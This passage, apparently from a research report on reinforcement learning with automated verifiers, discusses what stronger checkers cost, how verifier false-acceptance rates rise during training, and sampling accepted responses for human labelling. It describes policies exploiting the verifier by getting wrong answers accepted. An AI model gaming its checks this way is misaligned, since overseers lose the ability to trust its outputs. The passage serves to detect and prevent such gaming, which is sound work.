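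They had a perfect checker, but a developer would have to use a stronger, more expensive model. If that model cost ten times as much per verdict, using it on one step in ten would nearly double the cost of verification.

**Error rates on current responses.** A policy's responses change during training, so error rates measured before training go out of date. In the 10% tolerance experiment, the false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Researchers have used these measurements to diagnose failures, but nobody has tested whether acting on them prevents failures.

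Two measurements are enough for a published report but too few to catch problems in a training run that can go wrong in 50 steps. A developer could have people label a small random sample of accepted responses at every checkpoint. If 10% of accepted responses are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain at least one wrong response more than 99% of the time. The sample should come from accepted responses because a policy exploits the verifier by getting wrong answers accepted.
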